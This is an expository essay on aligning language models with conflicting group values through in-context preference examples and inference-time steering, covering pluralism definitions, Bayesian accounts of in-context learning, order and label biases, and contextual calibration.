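# In-context learning and inference-time steering for aligning language models with conflicting group values

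## Preference examples, group values and steering: the background

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers usually align such a model, which means training it to give answers that follow human intentions and values. In the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model towards answers that score well. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. This does little harm where people mostly agree, but where groups hold conflicting values, the average may suit only the larger group, or nobody.

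In-context alignment may offer a way round the problem without further training. A developer puts examples of a group's preferences in the model's prompt, and the model continues the pattern in its answer. The method is cheap, and a developer can swap one group's examples for another's in seconds. It's much less clear what happens when the examples come from groups that disagree.

### How a model responds to examples

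A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software then picks a token, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the single predictions, as *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) sets out:

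p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Because of the random choice, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that these stay fixed once training ends, so only the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, varies from one use to the next. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes the difference between fine-tuning and prompting in terms of probability. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected text, changes P(X), the probability the model assigns to text X in general. A prompt C leaves P(X) unchanged and instead produces P(X | C), the probability the model assigns to X when it follows C. For example, if C is the list of numbers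 from 1 to 63, the model gives a very high probability to 64, 65 and so on without any retraining.

In-context learning is a language model's use of instructions or examples in its prompt to perform a task, without any change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it and introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The paper's few-shot prompts contained worked examples, such as English sentences with French translations, followed by one unfinished case for the model to complete. They typically had 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction.

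Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task at inference time or recognises one from its training. The question matters more for values than for translation. If the model mostly recognises tasks, examples can bring out a group's outlook only to the extent that the training text already contained something like it.

### From good answers to rated answers

The first experiments in this line did not involve group disagreement. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) tested a version of Llama-2 that Meta had not trained to hold a conversation. For each test question, a search program fetched about nine of the most relevant examples from a store of 9,716 questions with good answers and placed them before the question. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 won 11.4% of comparisons without examples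 and 78.4% with the retrieved ones. With randomly chosen examples it won 62.9%, so much of the gain came from having any examples, and relevance added the rest.

Conflicting examples may make a model's behaviour inconsistent. When Han tested a prompt asking for a brutal insult with swearing, the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Of the top five examples retrieved for that prompt, two showed refusals and three showed ordinary helpful answers, and Han conjectured that this mix caused the inconsistency. This is a guess about a single prompt, but the same thing could easily happen with examples from two groups.

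A preference example is a prompt with one or more responses, marked by how a person or group rated them. Han's examples show what a good answer looks like but don't include who thinks it good. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), Adams, Hu and colleagues use a prompt that names a value (care), poses a question about a husband without friends, offers two replies, and then gives the letter of the more caring reply with a sentence of reasoning. Other prompts show one answer that a group rated highly beside one that it rated poorly. The choice of examples seems to deserve most of a developer's attention. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) reports experiments that tested a prompt's format, general instructions and examples separately, and the examples had the largest effect on alignment.

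Here is a short invented prompt in which two groups in a town rate the same answers differently.

> Two groups of residents rated these answers from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate).
> Example 1. Question: "My father wants to move in with us. Do I have to agree?" Answer: "No. It is your home and you can decline." Group A: 1. Group B: 5.
> Example 2. Question: "My cousin needs work. Should I ask my boss to hire him?" Answer: "Yes. Helping family matters more than avoiding awkwardness at the office." Group A: 5. Group B: 2.
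> New question: "My sister wants to borrow a month's pay. Should I lend it to her?" Write the answer.

A human reader soon sees that group A values family duty and group B values personal choice. But the prompt contains no instruction about whose ratings should determine the new answer. The developer has to decide that, and at least three ways of deciding are defensible.

### Three aims for a model that serves several groups

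Sorensen and colleagues formally defined three kinds of pluralism. To see how they differ, suppose that everyone in group A, which is 70% of the town, would say "lend it", and everyone in group B, the other 30%, would say "don't".

Under steerable pluralism, a model can answer faithfully from the viewpoint of a chosen group. Given a question x and an attribute a (a group, a value or a school of thought), its response must be consistent with a. If the developer picks group B, the right answer is "don't", even if the rest of the town disagrees. Members of the group can judge whether the answer represents them, or a scoring model built for that viewpoint can be used instead. Steering by a broad label can produce a caricature that ignores differences among the people it covers.

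Under distributional pluralism, a model should be as likely to give each answer as the target population is. For example, if 70% of a population holds an opinion, the model produces that opinion 70% of the time (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*). This works better for simulating a survey than for giving advice, because the reply a person gets depends on chance, and a common opinion comes up often even if it is harmful.

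An Overton-pluralistic response presents the whole range of reasonable views at once. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly produces false balance. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore use two scores. Coverage is the share of human-supported views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the model's presented views that have human support. Without the validity score, a model could do well by listing every opinion it can produce.

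The table applies the three aims to the question about the loan.

| What the model does over 100 runs | Steerable, group B chosen | Distributional, whole town | Overton |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lend it" every time | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "Don't" every time | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| "Lend it" 70 times, "don't" 30 times | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both views with reasons, every time | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

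A claim that a method "improves pluralism" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which column it belongs to and whose preferences set the standard. If the target population were group B alone, answering "don't" every time would match its distribution perfectly.

### Measuring the gap between a model and a population

Tests of distributional pluralism compare two lists of probabilities, one from the model and one from people. Three measures recur.

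Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, answer by answer. Suppose the model answers "lend it" 90% of the time and "don't" 10%, while 70% of the town answers "lend it" and 30% "don't". The differences are |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2 and |0.1 − 0.3| = 0.2, and half their sum is 0.2, so 20 of every 100 model answers would have to change to match the town.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(P‖Q), compares two lists of answer probabilities, P and Q. It is the average under P of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. Its value depends on the order of the two lists, and it is infinite if Q gives no probability to an answer that P includes. Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the average KL divergence of the two lists from their midpoint, and it is symmetric and always finite. Some papers omit the square root and report Jensen-Shannon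 divergence instead, so numbers from different papers are not always comparable.

A low score on any of these measures can hide a failure to represent minority views. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose option A and in the other 20% do, but the model chooses A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Over the whole population, both the people and the model choose A half the time, so the total variation distance is zero, but within each group it is 0.6. In another example, people split 70/20/10 over three answers and the model splits 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten prefers. Both examples are hypothetical, not findings about real models, but they are a good reason to look for results broken down by group.

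The figures also depend on how the researcher measures the model's distribution over answers. One can take the probability of each option's first token, sample many answers and count them, or ask the model to estimate the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable.

### Three set-ups that look alike

Discussions of "pluralistic prompting" often run together three different arrangements.

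A mixed prompt, like the invented one above, holds examples from several groups. The majority's examples can dominate so that the minority's preferences get lost, a problem called dilution. The prompt can also suffer from order sensitivity, where rearranging the same examples changes the answer. A related method averages the ratings before adding them to the prompt. An answer that half the people rate 1 and half rate 5 then gets a score of 3, the same as an answer everyone is indifferent to, and the prompt no longer shows that people disagreed.

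Each group's examples can go into a separate prompt, which the model answers independently, so other groups' examples cannot crowd out a minority's. *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used this method with four American groups defined by party and religious practice. The method fits steerable pluralism well, but someone must decide which prompt a given user gets. It also does not remove disagreement within a group or tendencies the model acquired in training.

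A multi-value prompt may state several values that one answer should honour together, such as stimulation and tradition, without mentioning groups or giving examples. *PICACO*, a 2026 paper on this kind of prompt, uses the term "Instruction Bottleneck" for models' difficulty in reconciling several values in one prompt, which leads to incomplete or biased answers.

Findings about one arrangement may not apply to the others. For example, a model that cannot reflect both tradition and stimulation in the same paragraph might still follow a traditional group's examples well when given only those.

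### Two senses of steering, and the access each method needs

The word "steering" causes a similar confusion. From here on, "inference-time steering" has its narrow meaning of changing a model's activations or output probabilities as it runs, without retraining. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between the prompt and its prediction. Activation steering adds a vector, a list of numbers, to them to shift the model's behaviour. *VISPA* (2026) presents a method of this kind for steering values.

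Decoding-time combination works on the model's outputs. Usually, the model makes several predictions of the next token, perhaps one for each group, and software merges them before choosing the token. If group A's version gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and group B's gives it 0.2, averaging them with equal weights produces 0.55. Another form merges or selects among several candidate answers. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) tested both a steering method ("model steering") and a decoding-time method ("pluralistic decoding") in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*.

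Many authors use "steering" more broadly, to include prompting. Chen and colleagues describe their prompts as a way to steer models at inference time. Adams and colleagues call their few-shot method a "steerable pluralistic model", and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among strategies that steer outputs at inference time. This usage is reasonable, but it counts few-shot prompting as a kind of steering, so we can't ask which of the two works better. Some methods also combine prompting with steering in the narrower sense. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) describes a method that starts from examples in the prompt and also uses activation steering, guiding the model with a vector taken from those examples.

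The narrow sense also reflects a practical difference in how much access to the model a developer needs. Prompting requires only sending and receiving text, so it works on closed commercial models; Chen and colleagues used it on GPT-4o. Merging next-token predictions requires the output probabilities at every step and control over which token comes next. A developer can't do this with a service that returns only finished text, but could still combine whole candidate answers if the selection rule doesn't depend on their probabilities. Activation steering requires the most access, because the developer must read and change numbers inside the model while it runs. This usually requires a model with public parameters and hardware large enough to hold it. Even for prompting, hardware can be a tighter limit than access. Chen and colleagues considered the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for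 their open-model tests, but ran short of memory and used the 8-billion-parameter version.

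## Theory: what happens when one prompt mixes examples from several groups

When a prompt mixes examples from groups that disagree, the best prediction depends on whether the predictor believes the examples came from a single group or from several. The most developed theory of in-context learning describes a language model as inferring where its examples came from. It clearly explains how a minority's preferences can vanish from an answer, although the evidence that real models work this way is mixed.

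### In-context learning as inference about a source

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising beliefs. It starts from a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence comes in. Multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that a language model does something equivalent without anyone programming it to. A training document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts text well has to work out early on what kind of document it is dealing with. They call this hidden property a concept. When the prompt is a list of examples, the model infers the concept that the examples share and predicts from it:

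p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model makes a separate prediction for each concept and averages these predictions, giving more weight to concepts that fit the prompt. With a short list of possible concepts, the integral is a sum.

The weights can quickly become lopsided. If two concepts start out equally likely, the weight of the wrong one relative to the right one is e^(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average, over those examples, of the log of the ratio of the wrong concept's likelihood to the right one's. If r settles at a negative number, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Unlike ordinary documents, prompts jump abruptly from one example to the next, so the proof requires each example to carry more information about the concept than these jumps add in error.

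Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small networks trained on 1,000 artificial documents from five random processes. The networks predicted better when the prompt's examples were longer or more numerous. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from one process, and also when the prompt's examples came from processes absent from training. The second failure fits the earlier concern that examples may not bring out an outlook missing from the training text. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) similarly argue from theory that a prompt may not be enough if the task requires behaviour unlike anything in training.

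The proof assumes that a single concept generated every example in the prompt, so the theorem doesn't cover prompts that mix examples from two groups. But we can still use the formula to work out what learners with different assumptions would do.

### Two groups and ten ratings

Suppose group A approves of a certain kind of answer with probability 0.9, and group B with probability 0.1. A prompt contains ten ratings of such answers, eight approvals and two disapprovals, with no labels showing who gave them. The task is to predict the next rating. For simplicity, we assume the ratings are independent once we know which group gave them.

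Take first a learner that assumes one group gave all ten ratings, and that A and B were equally likely beforehand. The probability of these ratings is 0.9⁸ × 0.1² under A and 0.1⁸ × 0.9² under B. The first number is 9⁶ = 531,441 times the second. (In the notation above, r is −0.6 × ln 9, or about −1.32, for group B.) The learner predicts approval with probability

0.9 × (531,441 / 531,442) + 0.1 × (1 / 531,442) ≈ 0.9

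This is the prediction for group A alone. Group B has disappeared, even though the two disapprovals may well be its own.

More examples make this worse. The odds in favour of A are 9 raised to the number of approvals minus disapprovals, so a hundred ratings with the same 80/20 split would favour A by 9⁶⁰ to 1. Even a narrow majority of six approvals to four disapprovals gives odds of 81 to 1 and a prediction of 0.89.

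The result changes if the learner still assumes one source but allows it to have any approval rate between 0 and 1. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, the prediction is (approvals + 1) / (ratings + 2), which for 8 approvals in 10 ratings is 9/12 = 0.75. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, a 2025 paper, draws much the same distinction by comparing trained models with two ideal predictors. The "memorizing" predictor considers only the tasks that appeared in training, while the "generalizing" one considers the whole family those tasks came from.

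A learner could also assume that the prompt is a mixture, with each rating coming from A with probability w and from B otherwise. The chance of approval is then 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w). The value w = 7/8 fits the ten ratings best and gives a 0.8 chance of approval, equal to the share of approvals in the examples. If the learner starts with all values of w equally likely, its prediction is only about 0.73 after the ten ratings, but would be 0.79 after a hundred ratings with 80 approvals.

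Finally, suppose each rating is labeled with its group, and that A gave all eight approvals and B gave both disapprovals. The learner can now make a separate prediction for each group. If it doesn't know either group's approval rate in advance, it predicts 9/10 = 0.9 for A and 1/4 = 0.25 for B.

| What the learner assumes | Predicted chance of approval |
|---|---|
| One source, either A or B | 0.9 |
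| One source with any approval rate | 0.75 |
| A mixture of A and B in unknown shares | 0.73, approaching 0.8 with more ratings |
| Labelled groups with unknown approval rates | 0.9 for A, 0.25 for B |

The labels improve the prediction for group B, but that prediction is based on only two ratings. There is a 19% chance that two ratings from B include at least one approval, and if one is an approval and the other a disapproval, the prediction for B becomes 0.5. A better model can't remove this uncertainty. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the error of in-context learning into the gap between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and a "posterior variance" that does not depend on the model. Only more examples reduce the posterior variance, and a small group has few examples in a proportional sample.

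The predictions of 0.75 and 0.8 are close, but one implies a town with a single, fairly agreeable group, and the other implies a town with two groups that hold opposite views. The difference would show once a user started to reveal which group they belonged to. Genewein and colleagues studied this situation by training small networks on flips of coins with every possible bias, then trying to prepare them for a coin whose chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. No prompt could do this optimally, not even a prefix of freely tuned numbers in place of words, but changing the network's parameters could.

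A prompt with ten heads and ten tails looks like the record of a fair coin. If three heads follow, the network should predict heads with probability 14/25 = 0.56. Someone who knew that the coin's probability of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and had no evidence besides those three heads, would predict heads with probability 0.79. Similarly, a carefully balanced set of examples from A and B could lead a model to answer like a group of moderates that doesn't exist. This depends on training, since a network trained only on coins with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 would still treat both as possible after the balanced examples.

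### How closely models follow Bayes' rule

Tests of the theory often use coin flips because the correct answer is easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models such as Llama-3.1-8B a list of flips and measured the probability they assigned to heads on the next flip. Every model started with a bias towards heads. Three examples noticeably improved the predictions, but even a hundred did not make them fully match the coin's true probability. The researchers concluded that most of the error came from poor priors and that the models' updating was broadly Bayesian.

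Another version of the coin-flip experiment replaced the examples with a plain statement, such as the percentage of flips that land on heads. Models without instruction training mostly ignored it and kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Models with instruction training did somewhat better. If models treat group values the way they treat coin flips, which is very uncertain, a sentence asking the model to answer for group B might have little effect against a long list of group A's approvals.

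*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) provides further support by testing whether models simply copy the frequencies in the prompt. After seeing only two disapprovals, a model that copied frequencies would give approval zero probability, while a Bayesian model would still give it some. On short prompts, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models, averaged over different orderings of the examples, were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies. On long prompts the Bayesian prediction and the raw frequencies agree, so the test can't distinguish between them.

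Other results are less favourable. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models a hundred coin flips, one per turn, and compared their predictions with the same (heads + 1) / (flips + 2) rule. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently became overconfident and moved too far towards 0 or 1. With a mixed prompt, such overconfidence would exaggerate the majority's share. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used a wider set of tests, including checks on whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, and found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context.

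It is also unclear how far this applies beyond coins. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof by Xie and colleagues holds under specified assumptions and does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. The Bayesian account seems to predict fairly well which direction examples push a model. But it predicts poorly how far they push it, which determines how much of a minority's view survives.

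### Learning several tasks from one prompt

The one-source learner assumes that all the examples in a prompt come from one source, and it loses group B entirely, so it matters whether real models make that assumption. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. In one prompt, some sums were answered in digits and others in English, French or Spanish, and the model had to complete a new sum. A strict one-source learner would assign this prompt zero probability, because no single task produces all four kinds of answer.

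Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four sets of tasks, using prompts that mixed 20 examples of each task in random order. In every set, each model gave a meaningful probability to the correct answers of at least two tasks. They named this "task superposition". They describe the output as a weighted sum over tasks, much like the formula of Xie and colleagues with "task" in place of "concept", but they call this picture an over-simplification.

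The weights did not reliably match the examples' shares. For one prompt with equal numbers of all four kinds of sum, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. A faithful mixture would give each 25%, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.29. Even with balanced prompts, Llama-3 70B generally favored digits and Qwen-1.5 72B favored English. Something similar could easily happen with values if a model's training had made one group's answers more familiar.

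A small network that Xiong and colleagues trained came much closer to the mixture learner. Each of its tasks was to copy one character from an eight-character string, and every training prompt contained examples of only one task. When the researchers mixed examples of two tasks, the output probabilities roughly followed their shares, with about half for each task at an even split. This is hard to reconcile with exact Bayesian inference, since the network's training gave no evidence that a prompt could contain two tasks. But it's good news for minorities, because it means a model can behave like the mixture learner without special training for mixed prompts.

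The paper also proves that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can perform K tasks at once with seven layers and K attention heads per layer. Attention heads are the components that pass information between tokens. The construction computes each task's answer for each example, marks the tasks whose answers match the one given, and averages the marks. It then uses these averages to weight the tasks' answers to the new question, so a task with a fifth of the examples gets about a fifth of the weight. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

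Larger models seem to handle mixed prompts better. Among Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally completed more of six tasks at once, and their output probabilities were closer to each task's share of the examples. Xiong and colleagues also examined "task vectors" in Llama-3 8B, which are patterns of activations that represent a task. The vectors for mixed prompts lay between those for the separate tasks. Inserting a blend of two vectors directly into the model also produced superposition, but with more irrelevant answers and a weaker correspondence between the blend and the output.

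This may not apply as well to values, for two reasons. First, a sum answered in French immediately identifies its task, whereas a single approval could have come from either group. Second, superposition mostly lasts for one token. The model then tends to continue with a single task, which the researchers call "generation collapse". The probabilities for a yes-or-no rating can reflect both groups, but a paragraph of advice will probably follow one group throughout, so its reader won't see that the other exists.

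Labels solve this problem only if the model uses them to pick out the right examples. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) mixed examples of simple tasks with examples of composite tasks that combine them. Adding more composite examples shifted the output towards the composite task and reduced accuracy on simple questions. The paper concludes that models did not properly distinguish the two kinds of example. Training may make a difference. *When Context Sticks* (2026) found that how tasks are scheduled during training affects a model's robustness to conflicting context.

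### Why order should not matter, and why it does

In the example with ten ratings, every learner without labels gives the same prediction whether the two disapprovals come first or last, because the likelihood is a product of ten numbers and their order doesn't change the product. Statisticians call data exchangeable if rearranging them leaves their joint probability unchanged. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) defines an ideal predictor that also doesn't depend on order, since it uses only the new question and the distribution of the examples.

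A transformer has no such guarantee, partly because of causal attention. Most language models compute each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. Each example's activations therefore depend on the examples before it, so swapping the first and last examples changes the activations used for the final prediction. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with causal attention can't put shuffled examples back into a standard order. It can without the causal restriction. Sorting the examples would be one way to guarantee the same answer for every arrangement, but a model that merely counted approvals wouldn't need to sort them.

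The other cause is position encoding, which gives the model each token's position in the text. Models need it to distinguish "A trusts B" from "B trusts A", but it also marks one rating as the first and another as the tenth. Removing it would not be enough to remove an ordinary model's sensitivity to order, because causal transformers with several layers can process sequences without it, as *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) explains. Consistent with this, *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found that causal models are more sensitive to example order than models that allow attention in both directions within the prompt. In the artificial tests by Xie and colleagues, accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between arrangements of the same four examples.

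Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a formal test. A Bayesian learner with exchangeable data must have the martingale property:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

Here z₁ to zₙ are the examples seen so far, and the equation must hold for every k. It means that the forecast for the next rating equals the forecast for any later one, and that a learner can't change its forecast, on average, by generating more data from its own forecasts. For example, the learner that saw eight approvals and two disapprovals predicted 0.75. If it generates one more rating, the rating has a 0.75 chance of being an approval, which would raise the forecast to 10/13, and a 0.25 chance of being a disapproval, which would lower it to 9/13. The average is 0.75 × 10/13 + 0.25 × 9/13 = 0.75.

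Falck and colleagues had six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, continue sequences of data, and checked whether their forecasts drifted. When the prompt contained 50 coin flips and the models generated 25 more, most passed the check, but GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. On data from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on a synthetic medical task written in words. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

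That conclusion holds for the hypothesis they stated, which was about exchangeable data. But the tests can't distinguish a model that updates badly from one that treats the examples as a sequence in which order matters, as it does in most text. Gupta and colleagues found signs that models treat order as meaningful. When they switched from a coin with a 75% chance of heads to one with a 25% chance halfway through a sequence, a Bayesian rule that gradually discounts older flips fitted the models better than the standard rule.

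With discounting, a minority's influence depends on where its ratings appear in the prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that each new rating reduces the weight of everything before it by 10%. After eight approvals followed by two disapprovals from group B, the learner predicts a 0.69 chance of approval, compared with 0.75 without discounting. If the disapprovals come first, it predicts 0.84. The predicted chance of disapproval is therefore about twice as high when group B comes last (31% against 16%).

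Chlon and colleagues replied to the martingale tests by asking how much order sensitivity adds to prediction error. They accept that this sensitivity rules out exact Bayesian prediction. But they prove that the average error of a single ordering equals the error after averaging the predictions over orderings, plus a term that is never negative. With 256 yes-or-no examples, the total error, measured as KL divergence, was only 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version.

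Small average errors can matter a great deal to a minority. If the correct chance of approval is 0.8 and a model gives 0.86, the error is only about 0.02 bits, but the model predicts 14% disapproval instead of 20%. The prompts in these measurements were also much longer than most lists of preference examples.

Chlon and colleagues attribute the order effects to position encoding. In a trained Qwen2.5 model, restarting the position numbers within each example cut the variation between orderings by a factor of about 21 and slightly lowered accuracy. The same change seriously hurt performance when the task depended on which example came first. They also trained small transformers without position encoding and found practically no order effect. This second result is weak evidence about ordinary language models, because the small transformers were designed to pool information in a way that ignores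 order, so the experiment did not test causal attention.

As a practical remedy, their work suggests running the model on several orderings and averaging the predictions. Averaging makes the answer less arbitrary, but it doesn't give B more weight than its examples already have. If the predictions tend to favor the majority in every ordering, the average will too.

### When dilution is a fault

The ten ratings also show that dilution isn't always a mistake. Suppose the aim is distributional pluralism and seven-eighths of the town belongs to group A. The town as a whole then approves with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, which is exactly the mixture learner's long-run prediction. Group B has little influence on this prediction because the group is small. The one-source learner's 0.9 is wrong even by this standard, because it gives group B no weight.

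If the town is evenly split, the correct figure is 0.5, and a prediction of 0.8 is wrong. The learner fits the examples in the prompt correctly, but those examples don't represent the town. A developer who collected examples from whoever volunteered might not notice the error, because the model's output would match the examples.

Under steerable pluralism, the same prediction of 0.8 is a failure when the developer has chosen group B, whose members approve only 10% of the time. A separate prompt for B, or labels that the model actually uses, would remove A's influence, but the developer would still need enough examples from B.

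Some of the conflict remains whatever the method. Suppose the model must give one answer to everyone, and approves with probability q. For a yes-or-no rating, total variation distance is simply the difference between the two approval probabilities, so for any q between 0.1 and 0.9 the distances to A and B always add up to 0.8:

| Chance that the model approves | Distance from group A | Distance from group B |
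|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Values of q outside this range only increase the total. Better examples, activation steering and decoding-time combination can move the model from one row to another, but none can bring both distances to zero. Choosing a row means choosing an aggregation rule, such as weighting groups by size or equally. That is a decision about fairness, which better prompting can't settle. An Overton-pluralistic response avoids the dilemma by presenting both views, but some tasks don't allow this, such as deciding whether to approve or remove a post.

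When a mixed prompt serves group B badly, the developer can look for the cause by giving the model B's examples alone. If the answers now suit B, A's examples were outweighing B's, and separate prompts will help. If the answers still don't suit B, and the examples are numerous and representative, the likely cause is the model's training. If each group gets suitable answers from its own prompt but the product can give only one answer, the remaining problem is the groups' disagreement.

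## Controlled experiments on the order and mix of examples

A controlled prompt experiment changes one feature, such as the order of the examples, and keeps everything else the same. Most such experiments use tasks with a correct answer, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. A few use the judgments of individual people, and very few use the preferences of groups. The classification results are still useful, because "approve" and "disapprove" are labels in a list of examples just as "positive" and "negative" are, but applying these results to groups requires extra assumptions.

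### Order and label effects in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put four labelled film reviews in a prompt and tried all 24 possible orders. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of GPT-3. Some orders gave accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing.

Larger models' scores varied less, but not on every task. On film reviews, the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread) was 10.7 percentage points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter one. On separating subjective sentences from objective ones, the larger model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points. Adding more examples did not reliably help the GPT-2 models either.

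An order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. When Lu and colleagues replaced a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 0.8 billion, accuracy with one order fell from 88.7% to 51.6%. They also ranked the 24 orders for both GPT-3 models, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Patterns of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives, were just as inconsistent. So a rule like "put the minority's examples last" probably won't work across models.

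*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found similar instability and traced much of it to three biases. The study tested three sizes of GPT-3 and one of GPT-2. With the smallest GPT-3 model, reordering four film reviews could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In a prompt with two reviews, accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive one first.

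Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to give the most common answer in the prompt. In a fact-retrieval task with four examples, GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although one of those answers was correct only 24.7% of the time. Recency bias, the tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, can outweigh majority-label bias. When three positive reviews came first and one negative review came last, nearly 90% of the model's predictions were negative.

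The third bias, common token bias, comes from training rather than the prompt. The model is more likely to output words that were frequent in its training text. On a balanced set of encyclopedia topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Half of the film reviews in the test set were positive, so any lean towards one label was an error. With a group's ratings, as in the A/B example, some lean is correct. Majority-label bias is then a fault only when the model leans further than the examples justify or when the examples come from the wrong group. Recency bias is a fault unless the order of the ratings is meaningful.

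### How calibration works and what it assumes

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which needs no extra labelled data:

1. Keep the prompt's examples, but replace the new question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability that the model gives to each answer. For one prompt, "N/A" received 61.8% positive and therefore 38.2% negative, though it should have received 50% for each.
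3. For each real question, divide the probability of every answer by the probability that the same answer received in step 2.
4. Choose the answer with the largest result.

Suppose the model gives a real review a 60% probability of being positive and 40% of being negative. Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative. In practice, the researchers averaged step 2 over three empty inputs because the choice of empty input affected the result.

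The vector p lists the model's probabilities for the real question, and p_cf lists its probabilities for the content-free input. Calibration computes Wp + b, where W is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/p_cf and b is zero. Correcting each answer's probability separately is enough because the three biases together mostly shift all the model's predictions in the same direction. For one film-review prompt, moving the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

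Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With four examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 improved from 59.1% to 79.9% on film reviews, and the 175-billion-parameter version from 61.0% to 85.9% on news topics. Gains were small where the model already did well, as when the larger model went from 93.6% to 94.3% on film reviews. Lu and colleagues confirmed that calibration improved accuracy in a GPT-2 model, but found that accuracy still varied widely with the order of the examples.

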